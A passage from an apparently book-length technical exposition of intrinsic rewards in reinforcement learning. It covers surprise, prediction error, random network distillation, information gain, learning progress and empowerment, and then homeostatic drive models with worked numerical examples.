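If the probability hardly changes, the image must resemble many the program has already seen, and the pseudo-count is high. For simple frequencies, the formula gives the ordinary count. For example, a digit that has appeared in 3 out of 10 observations has ρ = 3/10. After one more appearance, ρ′ = 4/11, which gives N̂ = 3.

Surprise, −log₂ P, uses the probability P that the agent gave to an event instead of the agent's counts. Oudeyer and Kaplan list a simpler reward, r = C·(1 − P), where C is a constant. Both rewards are larger for less probable events, but the simpler one soon levels off. With C = 1, an event with a probability of 1 in 100 gives a reward of 0.99 and one with a probability of 1 in 10,000 gives 0.9999, whereas their surprises are 6.6 and 13.3 bits. Total surprise also stays the same however events are grouped. Two coin tosses give 2 bits whether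 the agent sees them together or one after the other, while the simpler reward gives 0.75 in the first case and 1 in the second.

At D the surprise is zero because the agent knows whether it pressed the button. If its predictions ignored the button, and it pressed half the time, the lamp would surprise it by 1 bit each time it looked, as the coin does.

The word "surprise" has more than one meaning in this literature. *VASE* (2019) distinguishes the surprisal of an observation, −log p, from "Bayesian surprise", a form of information gain that measures how much the observation changes the agent's beliefs.

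### Prediction error

Prediction error needs no probabilities. With ŝ for the predicted observation and s for the actual one, the usual reward is

r = ‖s − ŝ‖²

Schmidhuber's *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990-2010)* describes an early system of this kind from 1990. One neural network predicted the agent's sensory inputs, and a second chose actions to maximise a reward that included the first network's prediction errors.

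Squared error is equivalent to surprise if the agent models observations as normally distributed around its prediction with a variance of 1. The probability density of an observation s, given the prediction ŝ, is then proportional to e^(−(s − ŝ)²/2). Its negative natural logarithm, the surprise, is half the squared error plus a constant. Aubret and colleagues derive the usual reward this way.

The assumption fits a coin poorly, because a coin's value is never near 0.5, but the rewards for the four screens follow the same pattern as surprise. At B, the prediction with the smallest average squared error is 0.5, so the squared error is 0.25 at every look. At C, the error is 0.25 at the first look and 0 after that, and at A and D it is always 0.

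Squared distances between raw camera images are a bad measure of how different two scenes are, so designers usually compare features, short summaries that a network extracts from each image. The intrinsic curiosity module of Pathak and colleagues (2017) learns its features by training a network to infer the agent's action from the observations before and after it. The features tend to omit details that do not help with this. At B, they would omit the coin, because the button has no effect on it, and the agent would stop earning reward for watching it. They would also omit the digit at C for the same reason, even though the agent has something to learn there.

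### A prediction problem made up at random

*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) lists four reasons why a prediction can go wrong. The predictor may have seen too few similar examples. The outcome may be random. The predictor may lack information it needs, or be too simple for the problem. Training may also fail to find the best predictor available. Only a shortage of examples indicates that a situation is new to the agent.

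Their method removes the randomness by changing what the agent predicts. It uses two neural networks. The target network f receives random weights at the start and never changes. It turns each observation x into a list of numbers, which have no particular meaning but are always the same for the same observation. The predictor network f̂ trains on the agent's observations to produce the same numbers. The reward is the remaining error:

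r = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

The agent tries to reproduce an arbitrary function of the current observation, so it no longer has to predict what will happen next. Because that function is itself a network, the designer can also make the predictor powerful enough to represent it.

With random network distillation, the reward for the coin fades even though the surprise stays at 1 bit. Screen B can produce only two images, so after enough looks the predictor has trained on both many times. The method is therefore closer to counting than to surprise, and whether it avoids the noisy-TV problem depends on how many different images the randomness can produce.

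The predictor might learn to copy the target network on every input, in which case the agent would no longer find anything new. To test this, Burda and colleagues trained predictors on images of handwritten digits, mostly zeros with a varying number of examples of one other digit, and measured the error on new images of that other digit. The error fell as the number of training examples of that digit rose, so training on zeros had not taught the predictor to copy the target for every digit.

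The method needs only a forward pass through the networks to compute a bonus. The scale of the error varies between environments and over time, so Burda and colleagues divide each bonus by a running estimate of the standard deviation of the intrinsic returns. They also rescale the observations, because the target network cannot adapt to inputs that are unusually large or small.

### Information gain

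Surprise can come from randomness or from ignorance, and information gain counts only the part that comes from ignorance. Let Θ stand for the way a screen works, about which the agent may be uncertain, and S′ for what it will see. Then

H(S′) = I(S′; Θ) + H(S′ | Θ)

The left side is the surprise the agent expects. On the right, the first term is the information gain it expects, and the second is the uncertainty that would remain even if it knew how the screen worked. The equation is 1 = 0 + 1 at B and 1 = 1 + 0 at C. In a mixed case, the screen shows one digit nine times in ten, but the agent doesn't know which one. The equation is then 1 = 0.53 + 0.47.

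Researchers define the gain from a single look in two ways. Oudeyer and Kaplan use the fall in the agent's entropy, r = C·(H before − H after), and cite Fedorov's 1972 book on the design of experiments as an early use. The other definition measures the distance between the agent's beliefs after the look (P) and before it (Q), using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P log₂(P/Q)

The divergence is zero if the beliefs have not changed and positive otherwise. Schmidhuber reports using it as a curiosity reward in 1995. At C, the agent's beliefs go from even odds to certainty, so the divergence is 1 × log₂(1/0.5) = 1 bit, the same as the fall in entropy. At the second look, the beliefs do not change, so both are zero.

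The two definitions give different gains when evidence misleads. Suppose the screen that favours one digit shows a 1 and then a 0. After the 1, the agent is 90 per cent sure that the screen favours 1, and both definitions give a gain of 0.53 bits. The 0 returns the agent to even odds, which raises its entropy, so the first definition gives −0.53 bits and the total for both looks is zero. The divergence for the second look is 0.74 bits, for a total of 1.27 bits. An agent that uses the divergence therefore earns reward for changing its beliefs, even if it ends up where it started. Before each look, however, both definitions give the same expected gain, which was 0.21 bits for the second look here.

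The reward also depends on what the agent is uncertain about. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, calculates that every throw of a fair die gives an information gain of ln 6 nats, about 2.6 bits. This gain is what the agent learns about the hidden state of the world, in this case which face came up. An agent that already knows the die is fair learns nothing about how dice work, so the result is consistent with the zero for screen B. A reward for learning about hidden states would make the coin as attractive as a reward for surprise does.

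Calculating information gain is easy for two possible digits but very hard for a neural network with thousands of weights. By Bayes' rule, the new belief in each setting of the weights is the old belief times the probability that this setting gave to the observation, divided by the average of that probability over all settings. Nobody can calculate that average for a large network. *VIME* (Houthooft et al., 2016) replaces the exact beliefs with a simpler approximation, a bell curve for each weight, and adjusts the mean and width of each curve to fit new data. The divergence between the old and new curves has a simple formula, though the program has to run its network forwards and backwards to obtain each reward.

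An approach that takes less computation is to train several models and reward the agent where their predictions differ. At C, before the agent first looks, one model may predict 0 and another 1. After training, their predictions match and the reward disappears. At B, well-trained models all predict even odds, so the agent gets little reward.

### Learning progress

An agent can also measure what it learned by how much its predictions improved. The obvious formula, which subtracts the agent's recent prediction error from its earlier prediction error, is wrong.

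Oudeyer and Kaplan explain the mistake with a robot that first watches a leaf in the wind and then a white wall. Suppose its average error is 0.8 for the leaf, whose movement it can hardly predict, and 0 for the wall, which stays white. When the robot turns from the leaf to the wall, its error falls by 0.8, and the formula counts this as progress although the robot has learned nothing about either. An agent would earn 0.25 in the same way by moving from screen B to screen A. If the designer ignores increases in error, the robot can collect the 0.8 repeatedly by looking back and forth. If the designer subtracts increases, the round trip earns nothing, but the robot still gains by ending up at the wall.

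The remedy is to compare errors on the same thing. In 1991 Schmidhuber proposed rewarding improvements in the predictor instead of its errors. In Oudeyer and Kaplan's version of the formula, the agent makes a prediction, sees the outcome, updates its predictor, and then predicts the same outcome again:

r = E(t) − E′(t)

E is the error before the update and E′ is the error after. At C, an agent that learns the digit in one update cuts its squared error from 0.25 to 0 and earns 0.25. A neural network usually learns in smaller steps. If each update moves its prediction halfway to the correct digit, it earns 0.19 on the first look and 0.05 on the second, so the reward is spread over several looks.

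Turning away from the leaf no longer causes trouble, but testing on a single outcome creates another problem. Suppose a program at B predicts 0.5, sees a 1, and moves its prediction to 0.6. Its squared error on that toss falls from 0.25 to 0.16, so it earns a reward of 0.09, though it has learned nothing true about the coin. Almost any update towards the latest outcome looks like progress on that outcome.

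Schmidhuber's later statement of the theory avoids this by testing the old and new predictors on everything the agent has experienced. If the ten earlier tosses at B were evenly split, the total squared error over all eleven is 2.75 for the old prediction and 2.76 for the new one, so there has been no progress. However, each test takes longer as the agent gets older. As a shortcut, one of the 1991 programs trained a second network to predict how the first network's output would change through learning, and used the size of that predicted change as the reward. For a coin, the upward and downward changes cancel out over time, so the second network learns to predict roughly zero.

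Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007), in *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, took a different route, which they called Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity. The robot sorts similar situations into regions and keeps a separate record of its errors in each. Its reward in region R is

r = ⟨E_R(t − θ)⟩ − ⟨E_R(t)⟩

where the angle brackets mean an average over a fixed number of recent predictions and θ is a delay. The leaf and the wall belong to different regions, so the robot never compares them. If each screen is a region and the program compares the last two errors with the two before, the agent's errors at C are 0.25, 0, 0 and 0, and it earns 0.125 at the fourth look. At B the average stays at 0.25 and the reward is zero.

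If one region contained both the leaf and the wall, the original mistake would return. The robot adjusts the number of regions and their boundaries as it gains experience. The length of the averages is a compromise, because short averages fluctuate by chance when outcomes are random, and long ones make the robot slow to notice that it is learning.

Learning progress is closely related to information gain. Aubret and colleagues measure it as the change in log p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the same outcome before and after learning. At C, p rises from ½ to 1, a change of 1 bit, which equals the information gain. In general the two match only approximately, because the change in log p depends on how much the agent has seen since and how well its learning algorithm used those observations. Belikov uses "learning progress" to mean the change in beliefs itself and treats the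 drop in prediction error as an approximation of that change.

### Empowerment

The rewards so far depend on what the agent sees or learns. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, proposed one that depends on what it could do. Empowerment is the capacity of the channel that runs from an agent's actions through the world to its own sensors:

𝔈(s) = max I(A; S′ | s)

Here A is the action, S′ is what the agent observes afterwards, and s is the current state. The maximum is over all probability distributions over the available actions. Engineers use the same quantity to measure the fastest rate at which a telephone line can reliably carry data.

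At screen D, an agent that presses the button half the time shares 1 bit of information with the lamp. If it presses nine times in ten, it shares only 0.47 bits, but its empowerment is still 1 bit, because that is the most it could share. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in an introduction also titled *Empowerment*, stress that the agent need not use its control, so it can earn the full reward at D without ever pressing the button. At the other three screens empowerment is zero, because nothing the agent does changes what it sees.

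When each action has exactly one outcome, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different observations the agent can bring about. An agent in the middle of a grid that can move up, down, left or right has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of empowerment. Next to a wall, it has less if the blocked move adds no new outcome.

The calculation is harder when actions are unreliable. Suppose the lamp always stays dark when the agent leaves the button alone but lights only half the time when it presses. The agent then sends the most information by pressing 40 per cent of the time, which gives 0.32 bits, compared with 0.31 bits from pressing half the time. The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm can find these probabilities. It starts with equal probabilities for all actions and measures how far the outcomes of each action differ from the average outcomes. It then makes the more distinctive actions more probable and repeats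 the calculation until the result settles.

Measuring empowerment only one step ahead can miss an agent's control. Belikov gives the example of an agent that chooses 0 or 1 twice and then sees whether its choices differed. If it chooses at random and forgets its first choice, neither choice alone gives it any information about the result, so the empowerment it measures for each step is zero. The two choices together determine the result, so empowerment over two steps is 1 bit. Researchers therefore often treat a whole sequence of actions as a single choice, though the number of possible sequences grows quickly with length. An agent with five actions has 3,125 sequences of length five.

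Empowerment also differs from the other rewards because, as Salge and colleagues point out, it isn't designed to make an agent explore. An agent in a state with high empowerment has no reason to investigate further, even if it knows little about its surroundings.

### Estimating control by working backwards

Outside small worlds, programs estimate empowerment. Belikov derives a convenient estimate from the fact that mutual information is symmetrical:

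I(A; S′ | s) = H(A | s) − H(A | S′, s)

The first term is the uncertainty about the agent's action for someone who knows only its policy π. The second is the uncertainty that remains after seeing the result. A program knows the policy, so it can calculate the first term. For the second it trains an inverse model, q(a | s′, s), which estimates the probability of each action from the states before and after it. Putting the inverse model into the equation gives

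I(A; S′ | s) = E[log q(a | s′, s) − log π(a | s)] + E[D(p‖q)]

where E means an average over the agent's experience and p is the true probability of each action given the two states. The divergence D cannot be negative, so leaving it out can only make the result too small. What remains is a lower bound that the agent can use as a reward at each step:

r = log q(a | s′, s) − log π(a | s)

On average, this reward is at most the mutual information under the agent's current policy, which is at most the agent's empowerment. The average reward equals the mutual information when the inverse model is exact, and the mutual information equals the empowerment when the policy uses the channel's full capacity.

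Suppose an agent at D presses the button half the time. Before training, the inverse model assigns each action a probability of 0.5, so the reward is log₂ 0.5 − log₂ 0.5 = 0. When the model assigns the correct action a probability of 0.9, the reward is 0.85 bits, and when it is certain of the correct action, the reward is 1 bit. If the agent always pressed the button, even a perfect inverse model would give a reward of zero, because the action would already be certain. The reward therefore encourages the agent to vary its actions as long as the results show which action it took. At B, the digit gives no information about the action, so the average reward stays at zero however long the model trains.

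The approach is older than Belikov's derivation. *INFOrmation Prioritization through EmPOWERment in Visual Model-Based RL* (2022) contains the same inequality for states several steps ahead. *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2015) compares a lower bound calculated from small images with exact values in worlds of at most 400 states. The maps of high and low empowerment matched, and an agent choosing where to go needs that pattern more than it needs correct numbers. The comparison covers only worlds small enough for exact values to be calculated.

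Belikov also explains why a program would work backwards from the next state to the move that led there, instead of predicting the next state. In a grid, only one move leads from a given cell to a given neighbour, while the next cell could be any of four. A simple model that predicts the average of those four may predict a position the agent cannot reach, with a large spread around it.

Another difficulty is that an agent's empowerment can be infinite when its actions are continuous. If the agent can set a dial to any position and observe that position exactly, the dial can carry unlimited information. If the settings follow a bell curve with standard deviation 1, the mutual information is 3.3 bits with sensor noise of 0.1 and 6.6 bits with noise of 0.01. The agent could also increase the mutual information by making ever larger movements. Belikov's remedies are to limit the range of the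 actions and to add noise.

Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues (2023), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems*, state that there is no known efficient method for calculating empowerment in arbitrary dynamical systems. Their method assumes that actions are small, so that doubling a push doubles its effect. This reduces the calculation to a standard problem about channels with Gaussian noise, in which the agent divides limited effort among the directions where the system responds most. Solving it gives the exact empowerment of the simplified system, which approximates that of the real one.

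| Reward | Exact calculation | Usual approximation |
|---|---|---|
| Count bonus | Possible when there are few distinct states | Pseudo-counts, random network distillation |
| Surprise | Possible when the agent's model gives probabilities | Squared prediction error |
| Information gain | Possible with a small number of hypotheses | A bell curve for each weight, disagreement between models, learning progress |
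| Learning progress | Requires testing on the whole history | Tests on recent errors, grouped by region |
| Empowerment | Possible in small discrete worlds, by counting outcomes or by the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm | Inverse-model lower bound, or the small-action method of Tiomkin and colleagues |

A program can always calculate prediction error exactly, but the error may still be a poor approximation to surprise, and a worse one to what the agent has learned.

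### Rewards that change as the agent learns

Most information rewards change as the agent learns, because counts go up, predictions improve and beliefs change less. By contrast, the can-collecting robot gets the same reward for a can on its hundredth day as on its first.

This is a problem for standard reinforcement learning, whose guarantees assume that the same action in the same state always has the same expected reward. Creus Castanyer and colleagues describe the problem as one of hidden information, because the reward depends on the agent's counts or its predictor's weights, which the agent can't observe when it chooses an action. To the agent, screen C sometimes earns 1 bit and sometimes nothing, for no visible reason. There may be no best policy that relies only on what the agent currently observes.

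An agent usually keeps a running estimate of the reward it can expect from each choice, and *Intrinsic Exploration as Multi-Objective RL* (2020) notes that past bonuses persist in these estimates. Suppose the agent can now choose its own screen, and each look moves its estimate for that screen halfway to the latest reward. One look at C earns a reward of 1 and raises the estimate from 0 to 0.5. If another screen reliably earned 0.2, the agent would look at C twice more and earn no reward, while the estimate fell to 0.25 and then 0.125. Slower updates would waste more looks, and faster ones would make the estimates more sensitive to chance.

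One solution is to let the agent see what its reward depends on. Creus Castanyer and colleagues add the counts, or an equivalent summary, to the agent's observations. If the agent can see whether it has already looked at C, the reward follows a fixed rule, with 1 bit for an unseen C and nothing for a seen one. But the agent then has many more situations to learn about. Four screens with counts from 0 to 99 have 100 million possible combinations. They expected neural networks to cope better with larger inputs than with shifting rewards, and their experiments supported this. The approach is harder to apply to random network distillation because the reward there depends on all the predictor's weights.

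Another solution is to estimate future intrinsic and extrinsic rewards separately, so that changes in one do not disturb the estimates of the other. Burda and colleagues did this partly for that reason, but found no benefit from the separation alone when both rewards ended with each game. Rescaling the bonus keeps it from becoming too small to affect learning, but can hide that the agent has run out of new things to find. Belikov warns that if a program rescales novelty within each batch of experience, the most unusual episode will still score highly even when all the episodes are nearly identical.

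Some information rewards do not change in this way. Flipping a coin that the agent knows to be fair always gives 1 bit of surprise, and the true empowerment at D stays at 1 bit as long as the button works. This empowerment depends on the lamp and not on the agent's past, so it looks extrinsic by Aubret and colleagues' criterion, like the reward for synchronicity. But the inverse-model estimate of empowerment rises from 0 to 1 bit as the model trains, so an agent that follows the estimate may undervalue control it has not yet practised.

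An agent can learn a lasting policy from rewards that disappear. Schmidhuber describes a world of red and blue boxes. Each red box contains a new pattern that is easy to learn, and each blue box produces random noise. A red box stops being rewarding once the agent has learned its pattern, so an agent that remembers only which box was rewarding will keep returning to one that no longer is. An agent that takes colour into account can learn to open the next unopened red box, which remains a good policy as long as there are red boxes left.

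## How does a homeostatic drive work?

To give a machine a motive like hunger, a designer needs a reward that depends on the state of the machine's own body.

In *A Reinforcement Learning Theory for Homeostatic Regulation* (2011), Keramati and Gutkin turned Hull's idea that relieving a need is rewarding into a reward formula that a learning program can use. They developed the theory further in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (2014). *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) reviews the work that followed.

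### From deficit to reward

The agent's internal state H is a list of the variables that its body has to regulate. For an animal these might be blood sugar, water and temperature, and for a robot, battery charge and motor temperature. Each variable has a set point h*, its ideal value. The drive D is a single number that expresses how far the whole list is from its set points:

D(H) = (Σ |h*ᵢ − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

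To calculate the drive, we take the gap between each variable and its set point, raise each gap to the power n, add up the results and take the m-th root. The drive is zero when every variable is at its set point. If an event changes the internal state by K, for example by adding two units of food, the reward is the fall in drive:

r = D(H) − D(H + K)

If the event increases the drive, the reward is negative and acts as a punishment.

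Suppose that n is 4 and m is 2, so the drive is the square root of the summed fourth powers of the gaps. If food is the only need, the drive is simply the square of the food deficit. An agent that is 6 units short has a drive of 36. Two units of food bring the deficit down to 4 and the drive down to 16, for a reward of 20. The same meal earns less if the agent is less hungry, and it earns less if the agent is also thirsty:

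| Food deficit | Water deficit | Drive before eating | Drive after 2 units of food | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 36 | 16 | 20 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | −4 |
| 6 | 6 | 50.9 | 39.4 | 11.5 |

The sated agent loses 4 because the meal pushes it two units past its set point.

### What the exponents do

Keramati and Gutkin chose this kind of formula because it reproduces four findings about animals. In some experiments, a rat must press a lever more times for each food pellet than for the one before. Rats keep going for longer when they are hungrier or when the pellets are bigger. A shortage of one thing can also reduce the appetite for another. For example, thirst weakens an animal's responses for food, and a lack of calcium reduces its appetite for phosphorus.

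The fourth finding is that animals tend to avoid risk. Suppose an agent with a food deficit of 4 can have two units for certain or toss a coin for four units or nothing. The certain meal gives a reward of 16 − 4 = 12. The coin toss gives 16 or 0, an average of 8, although both options provide two units of food on average. In a simulation by Keramati and Gutkin, an agent that could move between two compartments with the same average payoff learned to prefer the less variable one.

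The formula produces all four effects below the set point if n > m > 1. If n and m are both 2, the drive is the ordinary straight-line distance to the set point. For an agent with no other need, two units of food then earn 2 whether its deficit is 6 or 2, so hunger makes no difference. If m is 1, the needs simply add up, and thirst has no effect on the value of food. The order matters too. With n = 2 and m = 4, the meal would earn 0.45 at a deficit of 6 and 1.41 at a deficit of 2, so food would be worth less to a hungrier agent. (The 2011 paper prints the condition in this reversed order, and the 2025 review uses different letters in its formula and its condition.)

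One reviewer of the 2014 paper thought that these adjustable exponents undermined its claim to derive behaviour from what is best for the animal. This seems fair for the four effects, since the exponents could be adjusted to fit them. But the formula also predicts, unlike simpler models, that reward rises and then falls as a meal gets larger, which an experiment could test. Several earlier models multiply the size of a meal by the animal's hunger, so twice as much food always gives twice the reward. Under the drive formula, an agent with a deficit of 2 gets a reward of 3 for one unit of food, 4 for two units, 3 for three and 0 for four.

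### Why the agent has to discount

An agent that maximises this reward also keeps its body as close as it can to its set points, provided that it discounts later rewards. Keramati and Gutkin prove this for paths that end at the set point. If D₀ is the drive at the start and D₁, D₂ and so on are the drives after each step, the total discounted reward is

(D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + …

Each drive after D₀ appears twice, first with a minus sign and then, discounted by one more step, with a plus sign. Collecting the terms gives

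total discounted reward = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The last bracket contains the total discounted deviation from the set point. The agent cannot change D₀, and 1 − γ is positive, so the agent can increase its total reward only by reducing the total deviation.

For example, take an agent with a food deficit of 6 that can eat two units per step. It could eat at once, wait for two steps first, or do something that makes it hungrier and then eat:

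| Path | Deficit after each step | Total reward, no discounting | Total reward, γ = 0.9 | Total deviation, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eats at once | 4, 2, 0 | 36 | 34.0 | 19.6 |
| Waits, then eats | 6, 6, 4, 2, 0 | 36 | 27.6 | 84.3 |
| Gets hungrier, then eats | 8, 6, 4, 2, 0 | 36 | 24.8 | 112.3 |

Without discounting, the agent's total reward is 36 on all three paths, equal to its starting drive. The agent loses 28 by getting hungrier but regains it by eating. Keramati and Gutkin compare this to a walk in the hills, with height standing for drive. A walker who earns a pound for each metre down and pays a pound for each metre up will finish with the same amount whatever route they take. If early payments count for more, the walker does best to go down at once and stay at the bottom for as long as possible.

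Keramati and Gutkin concluded that animals need to discount the future to keep their bodies stable. Another reviewer, whose comments the journal *eLife* published with the paper, objected that the problem arises only within this theory, and thought it more plausible that animals discount because the future is uncertain. Keramati and Gutkin agreed that uncertainty was also a reason to discount, and withdrew the claim that theirs was the only explanation.

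The example supports the reviewer. The agent needs discounting only because its reward is a change in drive. If the designer instead penalized the agent after each step by an amount equal to its drive, the undiscounted penalties for the three paths would add up to 20, 92 and 120, and the agent would eat at once.

The same reviewer pointed out that an animal whose temperature reaches 45 °C has no chance to learn from its mistake. In reply, Keramati and Gutkin simulated agents that started 30 units from their set point with no prior knowledge and could move one unit up or down at each step. One agent stayed within 40 units of the set point for a million steps. Long runs of random steps in the same direction are rare, and an agent that turns back has already learned that moving away from the set point is punished. But when they ran 100,000 agents for 1,500 steps each, the largest deviation was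 61, so at least one agent would have died if a deviation of 50 had been fatal.

### Acting before the need arises

Animals often act before they have a deficit. In 1980 Mansfield and Cunningham gave rats a daily injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature, and always presented the same cue beforehand. The rats' temperature fell markedly on the first day, but the fall gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day the rats received the cue without the alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm themselves in advance.

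When the cue appears, the rat's temperature is normal, so warming up moves it away from the set point. This is hard to explain if animals only correct deficits as they arise, but an agent that adds up future rewards can learn to do it.

Suppose a cue warns an agent that its temperature will fall by 2 degrees one step later and return to normal the step after that. The agent can shiver now to warm itself by k degrees. It is then k degrees too warm for one step and 2 − k degrees too cold for the next. If drive is the squared deviation, its total discounted reward is

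−(1 − γ)(k² + γ(2 − k)²)

With γ = 0.9, doing nothing earns −0.36, warming by 1 degree earns −0.19, and warming by the full 2 degrees earns −0.40. Warming by about half the coming fall is best, because two small deviations lose less reward than one large one. Keramati and Gutkin derive this rule for values of γ close to 1. If γ is exactly 1, every amount of shivering earns zero, so the agent has no reason to prepare.

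A simulation of the rat experiment used 500 agents. On each trial, an agent saw the cue and chose whether to start a warming response. The alcohol followed an hour later whichever it chose, and the value of the choice was the sum of the discounted falls in drive over the next 24 hours. The agents gradually learned to respond to the cue, and their temperature fell less and less. When the cue came without alcohol, their temperature rose above the set point, as the rats' had.

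In a similar simulation by Yoshida and colleagues, a bell warned the agent of cold. The agent chose whether to shiver at rest, when the bell rang and when the cold arrived. Before learning, its temperature was consistently too low. It learned to shiver at the bell but not at rest, and its longer-term temperature settled at its set point of about 35.5 degrees. In both simulations the agent could choose only whether to respond, not how strongly, so neither tests the prediction that it should make up half of the fall.

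Keramati and Gutkin also predict that an animal could learn an arbitrary action for the same purpose, such as pressing a lever for warmth when it hears a warning. This would distinguish their theory from accounts in which anticipation is purely a reflex.

An agent may also tolerate a larger deviation for a while if this reduces its total deviation over time. Yoshida and colleagues give the example of fever, in which body temperature rises above normal while the body fights an infection. An agent that regulated both its temperature and the state of its immune system could learn to accept a fever for this reason.

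### Rewards that arrive before the food does

Digestion can take hours, which makes it hard for an animal to connect the benefit of a meal with whatever it did to get the food. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that taste and smell provide an estimate, K̂, of what the food will do to the body. The animal then receives its reward straight away:

r = D(H) − D(H + K̂)

The body still changes by the true amount, K. This could explain why animals don't find food rewarding when it goes directly into a vein, even though it relieves their hunger. It could also explain why they like saccharin, which tastes sweet but provides no energy.

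In a 1969 experiment by McFarland, thirsty animals learned to peck a green key for water. The green key then stopped working and a yellow key began to deliver water, either into the mouth or directly into the stomach. Only the animals that received water by mouth learned to use the yellow key, and they stopped pecking it as their thirst went away. Simulated agents did the same when the estimate K̂ was correct for water in the mouth and zero for water in the stomach.

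The proof that maximising reward keeps the body stable requires the estimate to be right on average. To model overeating, Keramati and Gutkin give tasty food a bonus T, which does not depend on need. If drive is the squared deficit, the bonus has the same effect as raising the set point by T/(2K), where K is the size of the meal. With a bonus of 4 for a two-unit meal, the agent behaves as if its set point were one unit higher. In their simulation, an agent that started 50 units short settled at its set point on normal food, but above it on tastier food with the same nutritional content. A robot that earned a bonus for every visit to its charger would overcharge its battery in the same way.

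### When one agent's need becomes another's

A homeostatic drive of this kind gives an agent no reason to meet another agent's needs. In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Yoshida and Man (2025) tested what would make one such agent help another. Their simplest setting is based on experiments in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh.

One agent, the Possessor, has food. The other, the Partner, can get food only from the Possessor. Each agent's energy is either high or low. High energy drops to low with probability 0.1 at each step and stays low until the agent eats. At each step the Possessor either eats or passes food to the Partner. The trial ends if either agent's energy stays low for ten steps in a row.

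Yoshida and Man compared four versions of the Possessor. One had only its own drive and could not observe the Partner's energy. Another could observe the Partner's energy but still had only its own drive. In a third version, the Possessor could not observe the Partner, but the Partner's drive formed part of its own:

D = D_possessor + 0.5 × D_partner

The last version had both the observation and the shared drive. Yoshida and Man trained each version 20 times and measured how long both agents survived, up to 2,000 steps.

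Only the two versions with the shared drive learned to keep both agents alive. Observing the Partner's energy alone made no difference, because the Possessor gained nothing by acting on what it saw. With the shared drive alone, the Possessor passed food very often, whether or not the Partner needed it. When it could also observe the Partner, it was more likely to pass food when the Partner's energy was low.

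In two larger worlds, too, agents learned to help only when they shared a drive. In one, the Possessor had to fetch food from one end of a row of five positions and carry it to the other end. In the second, both agents moved around a field, and either could have an accident that left it unable to move until its partner fed it.

A real agent cannot read another's internal state directly, so Yoshida and Man also gave each agent an outward "expression", a list of five numbers that depended on its energy. The Possessor learned to infer its own energy from its own expression, then applied this to the Partner's expression. In the world with five positions, both agents survived for an average of 2,147 steps with the shared drive alone. When the Possessor also observed the Partner's expression, the average was 2,625 steps, and when it instead observed the energy it had inferred from that expression,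 the average was 2,812. With observation but no shared drive, they survived for about 350 steps. A Partner that started at its set point and never ate would last about 333 steps in this world, so the Possessor can hardly have fed it in that case.

When the agents shared a drive, even an untrained decoder, which produced arbitrary estimates of the Partner's energy, extended survival to between 1,125 and 1,628 steps. Yoshida and Man did not expect this and could not fully explain it. The Possessor could evidently help somewhat without an accurate estimate of the Partner's energy.

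Yoshida and Man built the motivation to help into the agents by including the Partner's need in the Possessor's drive, so the agents only had to learn how to help. In the first setting, a Possessor with only its own drive predictably did best by eating at every step, because passing food always left it at risk of running low.

### Which variable is energy?

A drive compares two numbers, the current level and the set point. It looks a little like an information reward, but it fails the relabelling test because the designer has to know which channel measures charge and what level of charge is good for the battery.

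By choosing the units for each need, the designer also decides how bad a shortage of one is compared with a shortage of another. In the example with food and water deficits of 6, two units of food earned a reward of 11.5. If we measure water in units half the size, the water deficit becomes 12 and the same food earns only 3.5. Water now has much more influence on the agent's reward, although nothing in its body has changed.

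Some versions of the drive look even more like an information reward. Keramati and Gutkin propose that drive is equivalent to surprise, −ln p(H), where p(H) is the probability of finding a member of the species in state H. This connects their theory with the free energy theory of the brain. Yoshida and Man use this form in their food-sharing world, with a probability of 0.95 for high energy and 0.05 for low, so the drive is 0.05 when energy is high and 3.0 when it is low.

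However, these probabilities describe what the designer wants, and the agent does not learn them from experience. If a robot's battery had been low for months, another low reading would hardly be surprising, but the drive would still be 3.0. The formula is the same as the one for surprise, but the reward depends on what the readings mean.

### A reward that keeps coming back

Unlike information gain from a fixed source, the reward for charging returns whenever the battery runs down. A robot cannot increase its total reward by draining its battery on purpose. If drive is the squared deficit, falling from the set point to a deficit of 2 gives a reward of −4, and recharging gives +4. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the total for the round trip is −4 + 0.9 × 4 = −0.4.

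This safeguard works only if the designer counts the losses as well as the gains. If the robot were rewarded for charging but not punished for running down, it would earn more by letting its battery run low. Six units of charge would earn it 36 if it first let its deficit grow to 6, but only 12 if it topped up three times from a deficit of 2.

The value of charging changes from hour to hour, which can cause the same problem for a learning program as a fading curiosity bonus. An agent that learned to press a lever for food while hungry may keep pressing when full, until it learns that food is no longer rewarding. Keramati and Gutkin suggest including the internal state in what the agent observes, the same kind of remedy as for count bonuses. With four rooms and ten possible levels each of food and water, the agent can then observe 400 combinations.

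In 2011 they thought the number of combinations would make learning practically impossible without some way to simplify the problem. Neural networks have since helped. Yoshida and colleagues cite agents, including physical robots, that learn to regulate themselves using camera images and continuous movements. They also describe work by Dulberg and colleagues, who gave each need its own learner and had the learners compete to choose the next action. This made agents more efficient in complex worlds. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues, 2025) treats homeostasis more abstractly, as the problem of keeping several running totals of reward near their targets.

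### Needs and curiosity together

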